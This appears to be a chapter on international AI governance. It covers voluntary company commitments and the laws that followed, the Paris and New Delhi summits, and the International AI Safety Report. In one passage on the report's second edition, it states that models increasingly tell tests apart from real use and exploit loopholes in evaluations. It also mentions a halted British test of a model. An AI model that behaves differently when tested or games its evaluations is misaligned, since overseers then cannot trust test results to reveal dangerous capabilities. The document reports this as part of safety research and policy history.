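In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly reports that it asked Britain's technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The exchange illustrates a common worry that a government with a historic announcement of voluntary commitments to point to has less reason to legislate.

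Supporters of voluntary commitments expect the opposite. They argue that nobody in 2023 knew how to write a good law on dangerous capabilities, and that companies could try different methods faster than a parliament could. Legislators could then require everyone to do what had worked. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* noted in January 2025 that governments might incorporate company policies into regulation.

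The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which covers much of the same ground as the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code, while xAI accepted only its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign but remains subject to the Act.

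California followed with SB 53, which Fortune (2025) described as the first law to require frontier AI companies to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks. The largest developers must publish a framework and comply with it, or the state can seek a fine. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or on their way, and it uses all three laws and the EU code as reference points for what companies now have to do.

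Voluntary promises did not stop legislators from passing these laws, and the frameworks gave them something to build on. It is less clear how much credit the Seoul summit deserves, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and three leading companies already had frameworks before the summit. Seoul probably contributed by turning the practice of a few companies into something a legislator could call an industry norm.

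American and European laws seem to have improved the companies' safety frameworks. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as the legal deadlines approached. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune that competition had taken priority over safety because of a lack of regulation, and the later record supports him on disclosure. Companies that had treated the Seoul deadline loosely now face authorities that can penalise them.

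The record on clause IV is much worse, since four leading companies weakened their promises to pause as these laws were coming in. A company that is legally required to follow its own framework still gets to write that framework. Under SB 53, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, which is close to what the Seoul text already allowed. A company would therefore not be in breach if it removed its promise to pause before it had to act on it. Legislators have made publishing a legal duty but have largely not done the same for stopping. Companies made further promises at New Delhi in February 2026 and at the White House that September, but those were also voluntary.

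By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Their conditions required several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. California can fine a company that ignores its own framework, but it cannot make a Chinese competitor stop at the same time, so a pause on these terms would need an agreement between governments.

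## Paris, 2025: a statement without the United States and the United Kingdom

France hosted the next summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley Park. The organisers replaced "safety" in the title with "action" because they wanted the meeting to produce practical projects, and they widened the programme to match. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) presented AI as a technology that could transform health, education and work. The summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and international governance.

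Indian and French officials had prepared the governance theme for seven months in a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described a deliberately "broad lens" that included technical standards and ethics guidelines as well as safety frameworks.

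For France, the summit was also partly a pitch to investors. A few weeks earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, and European governments wanted leading AI companies of their own. At the end of the first day President Emmanuel Macron told the audience that French nuclear plants could supply the electricity AI companies needed, and called on the EU to simplify its rules.

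### What the statement says

Leaders did not write the text in Paris. The Council of the European Union (2025) had circulated it to member states' delegations on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
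- keeping it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- steering its use at work towards good outcomes for labour markets;
- making it sustainable "for people and the planet";
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

It then lists what the summit had done about them. Nine countries had launched a platform for public-interest AI. Participants had discussed AI's energy use for the first time at these summits and welcomed a plan for the International Energy Agency to monitor it. They also saw a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

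The statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "note" the companies' voluntary commitments. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", which mostly means false or manipulated content. The paragraph does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or biological weapons. In Seoul nine months earlier, ministers had hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks before the French summit, but the statement does not mention thresholds. Nor does it mention the first full International AI Safety Report, published twelve days before the summit opened.

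Toronto's analysts would find few promises to score in the statement. The clearest is a reaffirmed commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. Governments kept it, and both were at work by July 2026. The summit deserves little of the credit, though, because UN members had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact, which the statement cites.

### Who signed

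The number of signatories depends on the date of the list. The list that the Élysée, Macron's office, released on 11 February has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries. The other 15 entries are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and a consumer group. A later list, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with the statement, removes the duplicate, adds Cambodia and leaves out most of the organisations. It has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

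The Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, gave a higher count of 60 national governments, and Climate Action, an organisation that works with the UN Environment Programme, counted 61. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée had said more countries could join, so late signatures may explain some of the difference.

Either way, the total is about twice the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. This is partly because the Paris list names all 27 EU members individually, whereas at Bletchley the EU's signature stood in for most of them. But the list also includes countries that were not part of either of the first two summits, such as Senegal, Djibouti, Kazakhstan and Uruguay.

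China also signed, according to Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025). France had brought China back after it stayed off both lists of government signatories in Seoul. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China was willing to work with other countries on AI development and security.

### The American refusal and Vance's speech

The United States never gave an official reason for refusing, according to the Law Gazette. Alliance News, a financial news agency, relayed reports that American officials had objected to the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, mentioned widespread speculation that language on diversity and inclusivity clashed with the new administration's priorities. That explanation is plausible, but the best public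 evidence of what the administration wanted is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave on the summit's second day, during his first foreign trip in office.

"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began, in the version quoted by GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He had come to talk about opportunity. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four aims for American policy:

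1. American AI should be the world's gold standard. Vance said the United States had every component needed, from chip design to the leading algorithms and applications, and invited other countries to work with American companies.
2. Governments should avoid excessive regulation. Vance compared AI to the steam engine, Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*, reported, and warned that too many rules could kill the industry as it was taking off. He objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms.
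3. AI should be free of ideological bias, and American AI should not become a tool for censorship.
4. AI should benefit workers. Vance said it would never replace human beings and would make them "more productive, more prosperous, and more free", according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*.

He also warned countries tempted by cheap technology from authoritarian states that such partnerships meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", the German broadcaster DW reported. Many listeners took the remark to be about China.

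Vance's best-known line on safety was that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing", which The Washington Times (2025) quoted alongside his call to build power plants and chip factories. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic opinion piece, also quotes him as saying that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". His administration later reportedly sought to examine new models before British testers could.

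The speech suggests that changing an adjective in the title would not have won an American signature. The statement supports UN processes and warns against market concentration in an industry that American companies lead. The US government would have had little reason to endorse either position, especially in a text that China was signing.

The disagreement with France over regulation was narrower. In his closing address, Macron also argued for cutting red tape, but said AI needed some rules for people to trust it. DW noted that Vance had already left.

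### The British refusal

Britain's public explanation was nearly the opposite of Vance's. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister who had promised the House of Lords an answer, repeated these reasons nearly word for word in a letter that July. She added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

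Some observers suspected that Britain was following the Americans. A Downing Street spokesman denied it in an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, saying "This is not about the U.S." and that the decision reflected Britain's own interest in balancing opportunity and security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

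The British complaint is accurate, since the statement is vague about governance and omits AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks, a main concern at Bletchley. But the Bletchley Declaration was also vague, and Britain drafted and signed it. A government that thought the Paris text harmless but weak could have signed it and stated its criticisms. Britain's stated reasons are probably sincere but incomplete, and the wish to avoid a public split with Washington may well have tipped the decision.

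### The new bodies and the money

The organisers wanted projects, and several followed. The sums below are those announced in February 2025.

| Initiative | Amount announced | Who was to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | $400 million | French government, foundations and technology companies |
| Investment in AI in France | Nearly €110 billion | Mostly private and foreign investors |
| EU AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion over five years | A coalition of investors and more than 60 European companies |
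| InvestAI | €200 billion | The EU, together with private investors |

The summit's main new institution is Current AI, a foundation for what *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) called "public goods" in AI. It was to pay for datasets that commercial developers neglect, open-source tools, and ways to audit AI systems. Such work might benefit groups that are not a profitable market, such as a hospital network or the speakers of a small language.

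Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) names the French government, Google, Salesforce and the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations among its core partners. It also lists nine "country partners". France is on both lists. The other eight, including Kenya, Nigeria and Germany, had committed to "supporting the partnership", but the release gives no amount for any of them. The summit statement names India as a founding member of the platform, but the foundation's list omits India and includes Switzerland.

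The $400 million went to a new body, but some of it may have replaced other grants that foundations would have made. The release does not break down the total by donor or give payment dates, and the launch figure does not show how much has been spent. The MacArthur Foundation described the sum as an initial investment towards $2.5 billion over five years, which makes it 16% of the target. The target runs to early 2030, so in 2026 it is too early to say it has been missed.

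The Coalition for Sustainable AI had no comparable fund at its launch. France started it with two UN bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union, and 11 countries and 37 technology companies, including Nvidia and IBM, supported it. UNEP described its purpose as dialogue and "ambitious collaborative initiatives" to put AI on a more sustainable path. Outsiders can check very little against those aims, and a company could belong to the coalition and still increase its electricity use every year. The International Energy Agency's observatory was a more definite project, due to launch on 10 April 2025 and collect data on AI's electricity needs.

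The investment totals are far larger but much less certain. The French figure included €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, and between €30 billion and €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus. The two European totals cannot be added together, because the €200 billion for InvestAI included the €150 billion from the companies. That left about €50 billion for the EU to mobilise. The plan set aside €20 billion for four "gigafactories", large computing centres for training the most advanced models.

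These were plans to invest over several years, and companies that build data centres can delay or shrink such plans when costs or demand change. The announcements also gave no way to tell which projects investors would have pursued anyway, so the totals are weak evidence of what the summit added.

### Was safety pushed aside?

The Paris summit disappointed many safety researchers and campaigners. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports extreme disappointment among civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley. Models had become much more capable since then, but leaders now preferred to talk about speeding up. Loss of control over AI came up mainly at side events. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it considered the text vague and unambitious.

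Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he asked for more urgency on three subjects: keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and the coming economic transition. Vance would have agreed with the first, and the French had put jobs on the agenda, but Amodei thought governments were planning for a slower technology than the one his company was building. He is not a neutral witness, because his company gains from talk of powerful AI, but Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who was in Paris, came away with the same impression.

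In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the safety framing, although, as the title suggests, they were not satisfied with the result. France argued that AI affects everyone and that a meeting about frontier models has little to offer a country with no frontier companies. Access to computing power and data in local languages may matter more to the government of Senegal or Cambodia than how a laboratory in San Francisco tests its next model. The longer list of signatories gives this argument some support, though France also invited many more countries than Britain had and asked them to endorse an undemanding text.

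The Paris statement could have covered a wider agenda and still addressed the worst risks, however. The Seoul texts covered innovation and inclusivity as well as loss of control. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and many other Paris signatories had already accepted the words "serious, even catastrophic, harm" at Bletchley, so France would probably have lost few of their signatures by repeating them. Doing so would not have won over Vance, but it would have answered part of the British objection and kept the subject on the agenda for India, the next host.

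## New Delhi, 2026: the AI Impact Summit

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first of the series in a developing country and by far the largest. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers who took part, puts attendance at 300,000. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) put it at about 600,000 in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The lower figure is close to the number of registered delegates, so the higher one may include people who came only for the exhibition.

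The summit opened on 16 February, but sources disagree about when it ended. *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) gives 21 February. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026), published by India's state broadcaster on the evening of the 21st, gives 20 February. The government released the declaration on the 21st, which may explain the discrepancy.

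### A trade fair with a summit inside it

More than 20 heads of state or government attended the summit, along with delegations from over 100 countries. In the same week, more than 300 exhibitors filled ten pavilions, and for the first couple of days anyone could walk in. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said this was meant to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI.

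The organisers struggled with the crowds. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (TIME), describes long queues, motorcades that stopped traffic, and delegates who could not reach their own panels. On 19 February the venue restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall that was more than half empty. The authorities reportedly evicted homeless people from the road outside. The organisers also removed an Indian university from the exhibition for presenting a Chinese robot dog as its own invention. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, also mentions stolen exhibits and protests, but still considers the event more democratic in who could attend.

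Brookings called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Most visitors probably experienced it that way, but the diplomats had finished nearly all their drafting before it opened.

### The declaration and its seven pillars

Seven working groups prepared the summit under the themes of people, planet and progress. The hosts called the groups' subjects "chakras", or pillars, and the declaration has a short section on each. The wording in the table comes from the official text, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026).

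| Pillar | Main product | What the signatories did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources | "Take note" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a library of AI projects already in use | "Take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks | "Recognize the development" |
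| Science | International network of institutions using AI in research | "Take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging experience | "Take note of the development" |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on training workers | "Take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure | "Recognize" the principles, "take note" of the playbook |

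Taking note of a document is one of the weakest responses a government can give. Under the Toronto manual for scoring summit promises, even "welcome" does not signal a commitment. In the last paragraph, the signatories "remain committed" to "advancing our shared aspirations", which is too vague to score. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text.

Some of the products are more substantial than the text about them. Each entry in the Global AI Impact Commons describes, in a standard format, a project's results, its partners, and the money and skills it needs, so officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. Singh and colleagues report that African courts are now piloting one of these projects, the Indian courtroom system Adalat AI, helped by a shared history of common law. They also warn that the Impact Commons needs permanent staff and funding, and suggest adding projects that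 failed. Their criticism carries more weight than their praise because Carnegie India helped to build the Impact Commons. The Trusted AI Commons had yet to launch publicly when the consultancy DGA Group published *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) at the end of the summit.

### Who endorsed it, and what they left out

Endorsers kept joining after the summit, which explains most of the conflicting totals. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that India held back the text for a day to collect more signatures. On 21 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 endorsers, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.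 IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, making 91. The embassy's copy lists 89, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries, more than the ministry did.

The embassy's list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Ukraine, Israel and Iran, as well as Russia, which did not endorse the Bletchley Declaration. A text that all of these governments could accept in February 2026 was unlikely to require much of any of them.

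DGA Group gives the most specific account of what changed during the negotiations. A planned "AI Safety Commons" became the Trusted AI Commons, and "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, was dropped. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some of the products because it thought they duplicated UN work. Because the declaration "takes note" of these products, a government can sign it without backing the charter or the commons.

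DGA Group blames "external pressure" without saying whose, but the most likely source is Washington. American officials had reportedly objected to "sustainable and inclusive AI" in the Paris statement, and the New Delhi text does not use the words "sustainable", "inclusive" or "governance". Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and he could endorse this declaration without contradicting that position.

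Any bargaining over these words ended before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated nine days earlier, on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version.

Britain's signature is harder to explain. The New Delhi declaration has nothing on global governance and says only that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important. If Britain had refused to sign in Paris mainly because of gaps in those two areas, it should have refused again. Its signature adds to the suspicion that Washington's position influenced its refusal in Paris.

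The gap is widest on severe risks. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. Word counts are a crude measure, but the New Delhi text also lacks the words "risk", "harm" and "frontier". During the same week, Yoshua Bengio presented the 2026 International AI Safety Report in the city, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence". *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Altman also suggested an international body modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog. The signatories described AI as "an inflection point" but did not mention its dangers.

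### What the companies promised

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds models for local languages.

Their first promise is to analyse how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim is to help policymakers and researchers understand AI's effects. A labour ministry could use such figures to see which tasks people hand over to AI before any change appears in employment statistics. But each company holds the underlying records, so outsiders would struggle to check what it chose to leave out.

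The second promise is to improve how companies test models across languages and cultures, especially those that appear little in the training data. A model that gives sound medical advice in English may give poor advice in Hindi or Amharic, and its safeguards may also be weaker in those languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the pledge the first of its kind, though not binding, and credited it to years of research and advocacy.

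IAPS considers the package a retreat from the Seoul commitments on severe risks. The New Delhi commitments address different problems, and a company could keep both sets, but they do show what India asked for. Several of the leading developers gathered in New Delhi had weakened or failed to publish their Seoul safety frameworks, and India obtained commitments from developers on usage data and languages rather than on safety.

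It is too early to say whether the companies have kept their commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* puts the deadline for the usage insights at the next summit, in June 2027, so no company had missed it by October 2026. Companies are expected to report progress through the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary disclosure scheme that the G7 created and the OECD runs. Anyone checking in 2027 will need to separate new disclosures from reports that companies would have published anyway.

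### New money and old plans

The Indian government claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and another $20 billion for technology start-ups. Fortune, like Singh and colleagues, puts the announced investment at $200 billion. Two Indian conglomerates account for 84% of the government's infrastructure total. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres powered by renewable energy.

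DGA Group treats these two pledges as additions to data-centre plans that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already announced. But Singh and colleagues list Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city on India's east coast, among the summit's outcomes. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) reported other deals that first became public that week. OpenAI began a partnership with the Tata Group that includes a planned one-gigawatt data centre, and Nvidia announced work with local providers.

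Investors also had reasons to build in India that were unrelated to the summit. The country's data-centre capacity had already quadrupled since 2020, to about 1.5 gigawatts. Construction there costs around $7 per watt, among the lowest in the world, and the latest national budget gave cloud providers a long tax holiday for using Indian infrastructure. The summit probably influenced when companies announced their plans more than whether they made them.

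The government's own target is easier to check. India aims to have 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in its public computing programme by the end of 2026.

The building boom will also test the summit's principles on efficient AI, which India signed up to and which favour measuring how much energy and water AI systems use. Developers in India can build data centres without a comprehensive environmental assessment, and most existing centres are in cities that are short of water. Singh and colleagues cite a forecast that the industry's water use will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. India could act on the principles without another summit by making such assessments compulsory.

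### Did developing countries gain a voice?

Singh and colleagues think India showed that a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology and win wide support for them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told TIME that no credible summit in the West would have chosen the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". She liked that it made such goals respectable to discuss.

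The guest list also changed. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes how the organisation and an Indian research centre brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from developing countries to Delhi. The multilingual pledge is stronger evidence because it concerns what companies do. It addresses a problem that hardly affects English speakers, and the Seoul commitments included no equivalent.

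Critics focused mainly on the text. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told reporters that it consisted of "generic voluntary promises" acceptable to the industry. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reports Amnesty International's complaint that the summit had done nothing concrete about predictive policing, biometric surveillance or automated welfare decisions, and that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found civil society poorly represented, despite the efforts to include people. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, was still waiting for a discussion of the jobs AI might eliminate, an awkward subject for a country with so many software workers.

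Both sides have a case, because India had strong influence over the agenda but less over what other countries would sign. It chose the pillars and was able to put languages, skills and the cost of computing at the centre. But the final text lacks "inclusivity", which was India's own theme, and "safety", although India had accepted much stronger language about danger at Bletchley Park. The working group on trusted AI had proposed the AI Safety Commons partly to let developing countries share tests, so it would be wrong to blame the thin text on a lack of interest in safety among those countries.

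The Seoul summit had shown that a wider agenda need not produce a weaker text, though its text had far fewer signatures. A speaker on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, Carnegie India's parent organisation, argued that building a safety agenda more countries can join requires including their concerns.

The embassy's list is also uneven across regions. It includes all 27 EU members but only 12 African states, and Nigeria and South Africa are not among them. The summit's Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI came closer to developing countries' practical needs, but it is voluntary and only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it.

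India did its most consequential bargaining with the United States. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on chip and mineral supply chains, and it also signed a joint statement with Washington on AI. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, notes that these agreements tied AI governance to semiconductors, minerals and data-centre investment. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute had praised India for rejecting the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China. Joining an American-led supply chain in the same week fits poorly with that position. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* acknowledges that the partnership may bring India investment and technology but warns that it draws AI further into rival blocs.

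India could make that bargain because it has a huge market and a large technology workforce. Senegal and Cambodia, which also endorsed the declaration, have much less to offer in return for chips. For them the summit's value depends on whether the shared libraries of tools and projects stay open and up to date, and on whether companies test their models in Wolof and Khmer.

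## The scientific report and the network of safety institutes

While the summit declarations grew milder about severe risks, two products of the early summits continued between meetings. The International AI Safety Report, which governments asked for at Bletchley Park, reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do and what harm it might cause. The other product, a network of government institutes that test AI models, followed from the statement on safety science that leaders signed in Seoul.

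### Who writes the report and who can change it

Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Its procedure dates from February 2024, when the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gave the chair the final say on scope, writers and wording. The rules do not allow the report to make policy recommendations.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley Park can nominate one member, as can the UN, the EU and, since the first full report, the OECD. Governments chose people with quite different jobs. In the July 2025 list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, China's nominee was a professor, Japan's was a Sony executive and the United States' was a lawyer at the Commerce Department.

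The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can ask for a footnote or appendix recording the objection. The main text covers disagreements among scientists. On jobs, for example, the second report presents the views of economists who expect new work to replace what AI takes over and of those who think automation could cut employment and wages significantly.

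UK AISI, the British institute, wrote that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the report. One large difference is that governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, while Bengio's advisers have no veto. Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to disown the result, but it also lets any of them delay a sentence. Bengio can publish faster and more bluntly, but a government that dislikes the result can more easily disown it.

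Reviewers from governments and companies could influence the International AI Safety Report, but they could not dictate its text. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page goes too far when it claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* quotes Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, as saying that Ireland objected to early drafts because they neglected human rights, and that the team addressed this in later versions. He also said that an Irish AI ethicist, Susan Leavy, joined the core writing group. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the second report.

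### What changed between editions

| Date | Edition | Summit it was prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris |
| October 2025 | Key update on capabilities | None |
| November 2025 | Key update on safeguards and risk management | None |
| February 2026 | Second full report | New Delhi |

The interim version was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024), and the full version *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025). Two updates followed under the title *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one in October on new capabilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and one in November on safeguards (Bengio and colleagues, 2025). In an opinion piece for Transformer, a publication about AI, the writers said they added the updates because they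 thought the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report".

Some findings had changed considerably by the second report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

The concern about biological weapons had also become more concrete. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help in making such a weapon. This does not prove that the models would give that help. The report said it was still difficult to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would hinder someone with good instructions.

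The most awkward change for governments that test models was that models were more often telling tests apart from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a test could miss a dangerous capability. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published with the second report, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

The second report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Its evidence stops in December 2025, before British researchers halted their test of Anthropic's Mythos model. That test does not overturn the conclusion, since the researchers were able to stop it, but it does make the passage dated by late 2026.

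The report also covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first full report covered, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel. The narrower scope makes sense for a team with limited time, but it leaves less room for the harms that campaigners complained about before the Bletchley Park summit.

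### Have governments used it?

Governments have helped circulate the report. Britain published summaries of the first full edition in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home, and the Australian government's page *Second key update* (2025) republishes the November update and lists the Australians who contributed. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI wrote forewords to the second report.

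It is much harder to find a government that acted because of the report. The Paris statement does not mention the first full report. A year later, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) announced that the 2026 report's findings would inform the discussions in New Delhi. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had written in his foreword that safety and security remained "critical priorities". He also highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, much like those companies had made in Seoul. Less than three weeks later, he presented a summit declaration that did not contain the words "risk" or "harm".

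Bengio had not expected the New Delhi summit to produce a treaty. He told Transformer that coordination between countries "can be informal" and that summits help it along. The report may also work informally. Its panel includes an adviser at the European AI Office and the chief scientific adviser of Britain's technology ministry, so people close to policy read and argue about the drafts. This is a plausible route to influence, but outsiders cannot easily trace it to a law or a budget.

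The report has lost American support. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal commentary, described the first full report as carefully designed to build political as well as scientific consensus, with Britain, China and the United States all on the panel. For the second edition, Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) counted nominees from 29 countries, one fewer than before, with the United States missing. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It remains unclear whether they objected to the content or wanted to stay out of another international text.

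The practical loss is small because researchers at American universities still helped write the report and American companies reviewed it. The political loss is larger because, if another government cites the report in an argument with Washington about testing, American officials can now answer that they never endorsed it.

### A network of government testers

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leaders of all these members except Kenya signed the Seoul Declaration, as did the leaders of Germany and Italy, which have no separate seats in the network.

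The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed that it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British announcement described a "re-focus" and linked testing to public trust and AI adoption.

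The new name is a fair description of what the members were already doing, though, because their joint tests had been mainly about method.

### Testing two models in ten languages

The second of these tests checked whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) appeared on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in full.

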